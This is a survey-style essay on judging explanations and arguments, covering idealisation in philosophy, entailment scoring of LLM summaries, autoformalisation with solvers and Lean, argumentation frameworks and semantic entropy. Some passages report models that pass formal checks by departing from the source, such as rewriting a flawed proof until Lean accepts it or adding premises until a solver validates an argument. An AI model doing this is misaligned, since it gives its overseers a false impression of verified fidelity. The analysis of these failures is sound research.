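Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, adds that acceptability depends on what the audience is trying to understand. Her main example is the assumption that a population of animals is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene is, which matter less in larger populations. The assumption is acceptable when explaining how natural selection produced a trait, but not when explaining drift, because it would remove what the reader wants to understand.

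Potochnik accepts the assumption in the first case even if drift affected the trait, provided it did not swamp the effect of selection. Unlike Strevens and Elgin, she allows falsehoods about causes that made a difference. If Strevens is right, a reader can infer that whatever the model ignores did not matter. Potochnik's view doesn't support that inference, so on her view an editor who keeps the simplification should add a few words, such as "chance also played a part".

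### Whether the main points must be true

Other philosophers reply that people can understand a subject while holding false peripheral beliefs about it, but not false central ones. Jonathan Kvanvig defends this view, but it doesn't help an editor much without a way to tell which beliefs are central. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, proposes that a belief is central if getting it wrong would make someone much less reliable at making predictions or reasoning about the subject. For example, a person who dates the start of socialist realism in Russian art to 1931 instead of 1932 will make few other mistakes about Russian history, but someone who wrongly believes that a relative is a murderer will be wrong about many other things.

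Elgin's counterexample is Copernicus, who advanced people's understanding of the heavens although one of his central claims was false. Gordon answers that Copernicus did not understand the cosmos but did understand how the Earth moves in relation to the Sun, and that his mistaken belief in a fixed Sun was not central to that. This reply narrows the subject until the false belief is no longer central to it. Anyone who does that freely can defend almost any useful theory, so an editor should decide what an explanation is about before looking for its errors.

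A different objection comes from Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, who argue that false assumptions are only a convenience. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas without pretending that its molecules never interact. The result is

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature and *k* now a physical constant. *B* accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules and *C* for interactions among three. In a thin, hot gas the volume is large, so these terms almost vanish and leave the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. The longer calculation shows that the interactions barely matter without assuming anything false. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that only the approximately true parts of an idealisation help people to understand.

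In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik points out that scientists keep using idealised explanations even when more accurate ones are available, because a simpler account can show a pattern that the accurate one obscures. But she accepts that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, and that people on both sides of the dispute agree on this. An editor can therefore leave the dispute open, since neither side would defend a simplification that gives readers the wrong answer to their question.

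### Testing an explanation with reader questions

These accounts can be turned into a procedure:

1. Decide who the reader is and what the explanation is for.
2. Write down questions that the reader should be able to answer afterwards, with correct answers and the size of error that would still be acceptable.
3. Mark each statement in the explanation that is false or inexact.
4. Answer each question from the explanation as written, then again with the accurate statement in place of the simplified one.
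5. If an answer changes by more than the acceptable error, correct the statement or state where it stops applying.

Take the statement that gravity has the same strength at every height. In reality, its strength at height *h* is

g(h) = g₀ × (R / (R + h))²

where g₀ is its strength at the surface and *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. At the top of a 3-metre ladder, gravity is weaker by about one part in a million. At 400 km, roughly the height of the International Space Station, it is about 11% weaker than on the ground. Someone who uses the surface value there overestimates gravity by about 13%, since 1/0.885 is 1.13.

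| Question | Answer if gravity is constant | More accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does someone land after falling 3 m, ignoring the air? | 7.7 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| How long does a station at 400 km take to circle the Earth? | 87 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Why do astronauts on the station float? | They and the station are falling together | They and the station are falling together |
| Can a spacecraft coast away from the Earth and never return? | No, however fast it starts | Yes, if it leaves the surface at more than about 11.2 km/s |

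The simplification is harmless for the ladder. For the orbit, 87 minutes is close enough for a child who wonders whether a trip round the Earth takes hours or days. But that figure is useless to someone who wants to see the station pass overhead, because after one day the prediction is off by about a whole orbit. For the spacecraft, the answer is wrong however much error one allows.

The question about floating shows why true sentences also need testing. An explanation might correctly state that gravity gets weaker with height, but a reader who has seen astronauts float may conclude that there is no gravity at the space station. Gravity holds the station in orbit. Each second the station moves about 7.7 km sideways and falls about 4.3 m towards the Earth, which is just enough to keep it on a circular path. Without gravity it would fly off in a straight line. Readers would be less likely to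 make this mistake if they were told, falsely, that "gravity is as strong up there as it is here".

An editor can check whether readers have made the mistake by asking about a case the explanation does not mention. For example, if someone on a tower 400 km high let go of a ball, would it float? Readers who think there is no gravity up there will say yes, while those who understand that astronauts float because they are falling will say that the ball drops. Gordon makes a similar point about what counts as central. Someone who uses mathematics only to analyse football results still doesn't understand mathematics if they hold a false belief that would spoil most of its other uses, so the test has to cover a wide enough range of predictions.

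In the blood pressure trial, too, "about 1 in 10 people on the drug felt dizzy" understates the true rate of 12%, but a patient deciding whether to drive on the first day would probably decide the same with either figure. But a regulator using the rounded figure to compare drug A with a drug that made exactly 10% of patients dizzy would wrongly conclude that the two were equal. "Drug A lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg" is more harmful, because a doctor might choose drug A over a drug that lowers pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo, although the best estimate for drug A is only 5 mmHg more.

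As with any list of expected content, the editor can miss a question that matters. Somebody also has to decide what error is acceptable. Trying the questions on a few people from the intended audience is best, because a language model asked to play the reader may already know why astronauts float and so answer correctly from an explanation that would mislead a beginner.

### Studies of plain-language rewriting

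Researchers set different requirements for automatic text simplification. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), which compares two families of models on biomedical text, defines the task as using simpler words and sentences while strictly preserving meaning. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes an entry to a shared task on simplifying Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. The organisers of that task ask systems to remove unnecessary statistical detail. Removing confidence intervals changes a summary's meaning, so a system that follows this instruction does not meet the first definition.

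*Making Knowledge Accessible* also reports that earlier studies consistently found a trade-off: when models make text more readable, they also introduce factual errors, shifts in meaning and unwanted omissions. This finding depends on what the researchers counted as an error. If they compared meanings strictly, they would have counted replacing "12%" with "1 in 10" as a shift in meaning, whoever the reader was.

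In the second part of the shared task, systems check model-written simplifications for overgeneration, such as instructions that leaked from the prompt into the text or additions with no basis in the source. Such text is usually wrong for every reader, so a detector does not need to know the audience. The Writerslogic entry uses an entailment score as one of several signals. Another is the order of the sentences, because these errors tend to continue through a document once they begin.

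Readers may prefer a simplified explanation even when it misleads them, so asking which version they prefer doesn't show whether the simplification is acceptable. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), science and engineering readers compared summaries from outside their own field with versions simplified by a language model. They preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. However, the model sometimes replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with general phrases, which made the text easier to read but less precise. "NP-hard" describes problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. If a model replaces it with "very difficult", readers may feel that they understand the text and still wrongly conclude that computers cannot solve even small cases.

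The experiment on generics by Peters and colleagues comes closer, because it measured how widely readers thought a research finding applied. An editor could extend the method by giving one group the original text and another the simplified version, asking both the same questions, and checking which wrong answers are more common among readers of the simplified version.

### What an entailment score can and cannot show

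Scoring simplified texts with an entailment model is much cheaper than testing readers. Williams (2026) used this method in *Faithful by Design* on summaries of 200 clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one each for healthcare providers, patients and the payers who decide which treatments to cover, for a total of 1,800. Each prompt included an instruction to use only the trial record. A small entailment model then scored each sentence against the record.

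The average entailment probability was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the records supported few of the sentences. One annotator also rated 51 of the outputs on six criteria, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The outputs did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 or higher on the other criteria. Patient summaries tended to do slightly worse on unsupported claims. Williams considers this unsurprising, because plain language requires more paraphrase and inference.

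The entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For unsupported claims, the most common fault, the correlation was −0.06, so the scores were not useful for detecting them. With only 51 outputs, the true correlation could be about 0.2, but that would still be weak. One person did all the ratings, and nobody checked whether a second annotator would agree.

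Williams suggests that a plausible invented claim can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. This is doubtful because entailment models are supposed to class such claims as neutral and give them a low entailment score. A simpler possibility is that the model gave low scores to most sentences, including good ones, which left little room to tell good from bad. Williams also found that the model's contradiction score correlated with the rating for selective reporting, and takes this as a sign that the model can detect one-sided summaries. But the reported correlation is positive, and a high rating means balanced reporting. Unless Williams reversed one of the scales, summaries with more apparent contradictions were rated as more balanced.

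Williams then gave the models related research abstracts as background, which raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125. This increase is statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries. About one more sentence in 77 passed the 0.5 cutoff. The annotator did not rate the new summaries, so it is unclear whether a reader would notice any improvement.

Even an accurate entailment model could not distinguish a good simplification from an error, because it compares a sentence with the source and has no information about what the reader needs. If a reader asks why astronauts float and the source is a physics textbook, the model should reject both "gravity is as strong at 400 km as on the ground", which is a useful simplification, and "there is no gravity in orbit", which is a serious mistake. It should accept "gravity gets weaker with height", even though that can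 mislead this reader.

An editor can still use entailment scores to find sentences to check. A sentence that the source does not entail may be an error, a simplification or useful background, and the reader questions help the editor decide which. Williams likewise recommends using the scores for screening, not to replace human review.

An editor can often avoid the conflict by stating where a simplification applies. "Up to a height of 3 km, gravity is within 0.1% of its strength at sea level" is true, so an accurate checker would accept it. A pupil can still use a single value for every fall from a ladder. Elgin's point about detail limits this approach, because a beginner who has to read a range and an error for every quantity may never notice that falling objects all speed up at the same rate.

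## Checking an argument by translating it into logic

Advice and essays contain arguments as well as facts, and an argument can fail even if every statement in it is true. A program can often test whether an argument is valid, meaning that its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. But somebody first has to translate the argument into symbols, a step called *formalisation*.

Most current systems leave the translation to a language model and the test to a solver, which looks for a situation in which a set of formulas are all true. The procedure has four steps:

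1. The model turns the premises and the conclusion into formulas.
2. The solver receives the premises together with the opposite of the conclusion.
3. If the solver finds a situation in which all of these are true, the argument is invalid and the situation is a counterexample. If the solver can show that there is no such situation, the argument is valid.
4. If the formulas contain a syntax error, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.

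A solver that only checks whether statements are consistent can treat missing information as support. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes a standard way to match patients to trials. A model turns the rule "adults only" into Age ≥ 18 and a patient's note into Age = 52, and the solver Z3 checks whether both can be true together. They can, so the patient is eligible. But if the note gave no age, Z3 would still find that the rule could be met, since the patient could be 18 or older, and the patient would be counted as eligible. Testing whether eligibility *follows* from the note, as in step 2, avoids this.

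### A short argument and its missing premises

Suppose a chatbot gives a patient this advice about the blood pressure trial:

> People with kidney disease were excluded from the trial; you have kidney disease; so ask your doctor first.

The conclusion is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the translator has to change it to "you should ask a doctor before taking drug A". K(x) means "x has kidney disease", E(x) means "the trial excluded people like x" and D(x) means "x should ask a doctor before taking drug A". The premises are K(you) and, for every person x, K(x) → E(x). The conclusion is D(you).

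This is invalid. The solver can find a situation in which you have kidney disease, the trial excluded people like you, and you have no need to ask a doctor. Neither premise rules this out, because neither is about what anyone should do. Most readers supply the link without noticing, but the translator has to write it down. S(x) means "there is good evidence that drug A is safe for x".

| | In words | In symbols |
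|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | K(x) → E(x) |
| Premise 2 | You have kidney disease | K(you) |
| Added premise 3 | If the trial excluded people like x, there is no good evidence that the drug is safe for x | E(x) → ¬S(x) |
| Added premise 4 | If there is no good evidence that the drug is safe for x, x should ask a doctor first | ¬S(x) → D(x) |
| Conclusion | You should ask a doctor first | D(you) |

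The argument is now valid. Suppose the conclusion were false. Then, by premise 4, there would be good evidence that the drug is safe for you. By premise 3, the trial could not have excluded people like you, so by premise 1 you would not have kidney disease, which contradicts premise 2.

The solver has shown only that the conclusion follows from these four formulas. It cannot check whether premise 3 is true, and that premise would be false if a later trial had tested the drug on people with kidney disease. It also cannot check whether the formulas match the text. If the model had translated "the trial excluded people like x" as "the drug harms x", the solver might well have accepted an argument that isn't in the advice.

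The translator could also fill the gap by merging the two added premises into E(x) → D(x). Another option is to add K(x) → D(x), "anyone with kidney disease should ask a doctor first", but this makes the trial irrelevant. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". For example, adding "if the tablets are blue, you should ask your doctor first" makes "The tablets are blue, so ask your doctor first" valid. A model that adds premises until the solver accepts the argument will therefore always succeed.

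*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* describes a system that adds implicit background knowledge during translation and then uses a solver to detect fallacies. The system can mistake sensible everyday arguments for fallacies if it adds too little background, and miss real fallacies if it adds too much. An editor should therefore ask for the list of added premises and check each one as a separate claim. For the kidney advice, the editor would ask whether any other trial covered such patients and whether the writer would accept premise 4.

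### From puzzles to policies

Two systems from 2023 established this approach. Logic-LM could translate into several formal languages and returned the solver's error messages to the model. LINC translated each problem into first-order logic several times, ran a program called Prover9 on each translation, and took a majority vote over the answers, which were valid, invalid or unknown. Neither safeguard directly checks that a translation keeps the original meaning. Error messages reveal malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning, and the majority answer can come from wrong translations.

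Researchers often test such systems on FOLIO, a dataset of English premises and conclusions with translations into first-order logic. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin used FOLIO and another logic dataset, ProofWriter, to test a pipeline that ends in Z3. The premises in such exercises are meant to contain what the conclusion needs, so the translator rarely faces the problem in the kidney argument.

*VeriCoT* (2025) checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. If the existing vocabulary cannot express a step, the model adds new terms and tries again, up to three times. If those attempts fail, the system marks the step as untranslatable, so an editor can tell which steps failed the check and which were never checked.

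### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, such as a refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A model translates the policy into logical rules once, in advance, and experts can correct the result. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion that use the policy's vocabulary. A solver compares the three translations, and by default the checker gives a verdict only if all three agree.

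Suppose the policy is "Patients with kidney disease must ask a doctor before taking drug A". The main verdicts would be:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy | "You have kidney disease, so you must ask a doctor first" |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the policy | "You have kidney disease, so you need not ask a doctor first" |
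| Satisfiable | The conclusion is possible but does not follow | "You are 60, so you must ask a doctor first" |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations differ | "You had a kidney problem once, so you must ask a doctor first" |
| No translation | The policy has no terms for the text | "The tablets are blue" |

A solver works best when several rules interact. In An and colleagues' example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee to use a discount. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 each and count as $1, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

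Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right, but the solver found that it costs $35.34 with 15 credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. But the counterexample depends on Amazon's reading of "the final expense" as what the visitor spends on credits and cash. If the tax applied to the full price before credits, the cheapest visit would cost $35.75 and the chatbot would be right. The solver's arithmetic is exact on either reading, but someone has to choose which one to use.

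AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" for this product, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The paper by An and colleagues reports *soundness* above 99%, defined as 1 minus the fraction of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%.

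An and colleagues tested the checker on 1,689 statements from the ConditionalQA-logic benchmark, of which 1,131 were valid. They compared it with language models acting as judges.

| Method | Valid statements approved (of 1,131) | Other statements approved (of 558) | Soundness | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
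| Amazon's checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three model judgements agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

In its strictest setting, Amazon's checker approved only 15% of the valid statements and judged 42.4% of all statements correctly. It made few wrong approvals partly because it approved so few statements. About 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with 1 in 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that has a person review everything the checker doesn't approve may still want the strict setting, because it approves only 10 of the 558 statements that aren't valid. But the person would also have to read 962 valid ones. All these figures come from Amazon's own researchers.

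### Checking the translation

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) surveys 81 papers and proposes a definition under which a formula formalises a sentence only relative to a criterion of equivalence, chosen to preserve the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, the definition adds a second criterion that a computer can apply as a stand-in for the first. Several recent methods provide a criterion of this second kind.

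**Round-trip comparison.** Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again (*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, 2026). The Z3 solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs by the same model, 79% to 86% passed. A small entailment model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.5 to 2.5 times as often for failing rules as for passing ones.

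One of the researchers also read 25 rules without seeing the verdicts. The formula was faithful for 13 of the 14 passing rules and 8 of the 11 failing ones, and the other four had only minor faults. Because the sample contains no serious mistranslation, it gives no evidence of how often the check would miss one. The check can miss some. For example, if a rule reads "Ask a doctor first unless a specialist has approved the drug" and the first translation drops the exception, the English version made from that formula will also lack it, and the second formula will match the first.

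**Probes.** Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, work on mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A model reads the original sentence and writes *probes*, statements that should or should not follow from it. The system then translates the probes into Lean and tests which of them follow from the formal version of the sentence.

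The same idea works for the kidney argument. "The trial excluded people with kidney disease" should imply "If Ann has kidney disease, the trial excluded people like her", but not "Everyone the trial excluded had kidney disease". A translation that reverses the implication to E(x) → K(x) fails both probes.

Mohammad and Sheikh report that their method detected 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones, while a language model used as a judge detected 63.3%. The probes target four kinds of error, such as swapping "for every" with "there is" or dropping a condition. The benchmark sorts its errors into the same four kinds, so other errors may be harder to find. The method also cannot detect a difference in convention that leaves every probe's result unchanged. The probes must be translated too, and these smaller translations may also be unfaithful.

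**Asking the writer.** Some sentences have two reasonable translations, and comparing the formulas can't show which one the writer meant. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) addresses this for comments that describe what Java code should do. Its tool, Monty, generates several formal versions of a comment and scores how well each matches it. Monty then runs the code on automatically generated inputs to see which versions hold. It keeps both the most likely version that the code satisfies and the most likely one that it violates, because assuming that the code is correct would hide bugs. If both remain plausible, Monty finds a concrete case on which they differ and prompts the programmer about it.

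With a fairly small model, Monty's accuracy rose from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. However, Liu and colleagues simulated the programmer with a program that had the right answer, whereas a real writer may be unsure. The method also relies on running code, which an essay doesn't have.

Editors can still use concrete questions to clarify an ambiguous phrase. For example, "has kidney disease" could include or exclude someone who had it as a child and recovered. An editor can ask the writer whether that person should see a doctor first, and the writer can answer without reading a formula. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* automates a similar check, using a model to generate concrete cases and a solver to test the general formula against them.

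Even the reference translations that researchers use for scoring can be faulty. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into a logic for sequences of events. Its developers found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in the existing benchmarks that they removed 48.43% of the data before testing. The system scored 96.4% and 100% on the two most strictly filtered sets. Its main limitation on real driving laws was that the formal vocabulary lacked terms the laws needed.

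### When the proof is correct but the text is wrong

Mathematics ought to be the easiest case, since its prose is unusually precise and Lean's checks are strict. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that even a complete Lean proof does not show that the prose proof is correct. Their simplest example is the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, according to which p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are never negative for these values of x. At x = 0 this expression is −1, while p(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into a Lean proof. The model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it.

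The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the prose proof is wrong. This can happen because the model usually revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the formal proof establishes the formal theorem. If the prose argument contains an error, the model has to depart from it to get a proof that Lean accepts. Similarly, a model could make the kidney argument valid by adding a rule that never mentions the trial.

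Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's recently announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One lemma in the prose paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. The Lean code therefore does not confirm the lemma as printed, though the lemma may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct.

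Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to check that the new English matches the Lean code and that its reasoning matches the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their claim is about a procedure that would work for every possible text, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with one Lean theorem, as they did with help from GPT-6 Astra.

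How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants to use the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, as long as the theorem's statement was translated correctly. A student who wants to learn the argument, or a researcher who wants to reuse the lemma, needs the prose to be right.

### Arguments that later information can defeat

Another drawback of ordinary logic for advice is that a valid argument stays valid whatever one adds to its premises. If the patient's kidney specialist has already approved drug A, most people would drop the advice to ask a doctor first, but the four formal premises still prove it. The translator would have to write this and every other exception into premise 4.

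In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simpler structure. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The framework leaves out the arguments' content. The *grounded* set is the most cautious choice of arguments to accept. To find it, a program first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this second step until nothing changes.

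Take three arguments:

- A: Drug A lowered blood pressure in the trial, so you should take it.
- B: You have kidney disease, and the trial excluded people who do, so its result does not support recommending the drug to you.
- C: Your doctor has checked your kidneys and cleared you to take the drug, so B's objection does not apply.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C first. It then accepts A, because C attacks A's only attacker, B. The grounded set is A and C. Without C, nothing attacks B, so the program accepts B and leaves out A, which B attacks. The grounded set is then B alone.

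Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, but a later system, ASPIC+, derives them from the structure of the arguments. ASPIC+ has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and *defeasible* rules, which normally hold. An argument can *rebut* another by reaching the opposite conclusion, *undercut* it by showing that one of its defeasible rules doesn't apply, or *undermine* it by attacking a premise. B undercuts A because it denies that the trial result is a reason for this patient to take the drug.

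A small change in wording would change the outcome. If B concluded "you should not take drug A", A and B would rebut each other. Without C, neither would be acceptable unless somebody had ranked one rule above the other. If B's rule ranked higher, B would defeat A. So whoever translates the text has to decide whether kidney disease is a reason against the drug or only a gap in the evidence for it.

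*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring arguments of this kind in plain English. The tool uses ASPIC-, a variant of ASPIC+ that also allows an argument to rebut conclusions reached by strict rules. A person supplies the facts, assumptions, rules and rankings. A language model can turn a plain-English statement into a proposed rule, but the tool applies the rule only after the person has seen and approved it. A conventional program then works out the arguments and attacks from the rules and labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided.

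The program therefore computes the attacks from the person's rules. For example, if the person enters a rule that kidney disease makes the trial result inapplicable, the program will find that B attacks A. Without that rule, there is no B, and the program will accept A. The largest built-in example, a court case about who owned a baseball, has 38 rules and 20 assumptions, which yield 77 arguments and 24 attacks. The tool can immediately show how switching off an assumption would change the conclusions, but it can't detect a consideration that everyone left out. Bowers and colleagues also note that two runs of the model may translate the same request differently.

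### What the checks establish for a policy and for an essay

These methods work best on texts governed by fixed rules, such as answers about refunds, entry fees or eligibility. Experts can check the formal rules once, and the program can then apply them to thousands of answers. A "valid" verdict shows that the answer follows from those rules, provided that the program translated the answer correctly. The checker can assess only what the rules have terms for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The checker might approve the claim if the policy has no term for whether a note is genuine. AWS also advises customers to supply documents with unambiguous rules.

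An essay has no such rules. Suppose an essay's argument is that doctors should prescribe drug A more often because it lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the placebo and 88% of patients on it felt no dizziness. The translator would have to add premises about how much benefit justifies how much dizziness, what other drugs achieve, and whether the trial's patients resemble other patients. Each of these premises could be disputed, and the next essay will need different ones. A "valid" verdict would show only that the conclusion follows from all the premises, including the added ones.

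A solver can still help an editor find contradictions in an essay, for example if one paragraph says that the trial was open to all adults aged 40 to 65 and another says that it excluded people with kidney disease. This check should come first, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The solver can also test whether the conclusion still follows when the editor removes one premise at a time. If the conclusion depends on the premise "other drugs for mild high blood pressure work no better", and the essay never mentions other drugs, the editor can ask the writer for evidence about them.

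## Deciding whether two texts mean the same

An editor who rewrites the trial summary for patients has to decide whether the new version has the same content as the old one. Graders make the same judgment when they compare an answer with a reference answer, and programs need a test for it when they merge repeated answers before counting them. Researchers also have to judge this in their controls, for example when they reword a fact in a source to measure how much an omission score depends on wording alone. A solver can often determine whether two formulas are equivalent, but checking ordinary sentences requires another method.

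### Entailment in both directions

The usual test is whether each text entails the other. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses this test and requires the entailment to hold in the context of a question. For example, "Einstein" is not a sentence by itself, but as an answer to "Who developed relativity?" it entails "He is Albert Einstein", and vice versa.

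For longer texts, the two directions amount to checking for faithfulness and omissions. A summary only has to be faithful throughout, but a translation or rewording must also leave nothing out.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known use of the two-way test is to detect answers that a model has made up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model that lacks the answer to a question will give different answers when asked repeatedly. The method samples ten answers to the same question, groups those that entail each other, and computes the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the answer may be arbitrary.

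Suppose someone asks a model ten times how far systolic pressure fell with drug A. Eight answers amount to 8 mmHg in various wordings, one gives 3 mmHg and one gives 5 mmHg. In the simplest version of the method, which counts the answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.92 bits

If a program treated all ten wordings as different answers, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the model would look far less certain than it was.

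Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC-ROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact wordings. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If all ten answers credited the drug with the whole fall of 8 mmHg, the entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors.

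They also report a grouping error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Most people asking that question would probably treat the two answers as the same.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule because their entailment model missed too many matches. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". If the program compares each new answer with the first member of a group, and "1998" came first, all three answers end up in one group and the entropy is zero, even though the two full dates contradict each other.

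### How well the grouping has held up

Later studies have mostly found problems with the comparison step. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several ready-made ways to compare answers, using 1,000 pairs for each test.

| Pair of answers | Method of comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct, very different lengths | Entailment model | 0.29 |
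| A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Entailment model | 0.27 |
| Contradictory, with only the key fact changed | Sentence embeddings | 0.91 |

Sentence embeddings represent each text as a list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. The embeddings of "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" were nearly identical, while entailment models classified answers that differed only in length as having different meanings.

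Hoche and colleagues then trained their own comparison model on questions that a language model had answered several times. They assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same and that a correct and an incorrect answer never do. Using this model in existing uncertainty methods raised the best average AUC-ROC from 0.68 to 0.76. The assumption works for questions with one short answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" It works less well for the drug trial, where "8 mmHg" and "8 mmHg, compared with 3 mmHg on the placebo" could both be correct answers about the patients on drug A, but only the second shows that the drug shouldn't be credited with the whole fall.

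For very short answers, comparing the words directly may be enough. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced a comparison of normalised text with a small entailment model on two sets of trivia questions, the AUC-ROC of every method based on agreement fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 0.75 to 0.60, for requests that a model sends to other software. Two such requests are equivalent if they call the same functions with equivalent arguments, and an entailment model has not learned to judge this kind of structural equivalence. This result comes from one model and one set of tasks.

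Other figures are more favourable. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's and found pairwise agreement of 0.79 to 0.89, depending on the method and the set of questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors came from splitting up long-winded refusals. The grouping therefore works fairly well on trivia, but none of these figures covers advice or explanations.

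### Where the two-way test fails

Better models would not remove every error, because the test itself can give the wrong answer. If "entails" means strict logical implication, every mathematical truth entails every other. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible circumstance, so neither can be true while the other is false. Each therefore entails the other, and they pass the test even though they mean different things.

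The definition based on what a typical reader would infer helps, since hardly anyone learns about primes from reading that 2 + 2 = 4. But a grader told to accept any "mathematically equivalent" answer can still go wrong. A student asked to factorise x² − 1 could write "x² − 1", which equals the reference answer (x − 1)(x + 1) for every x but isn't factorised.

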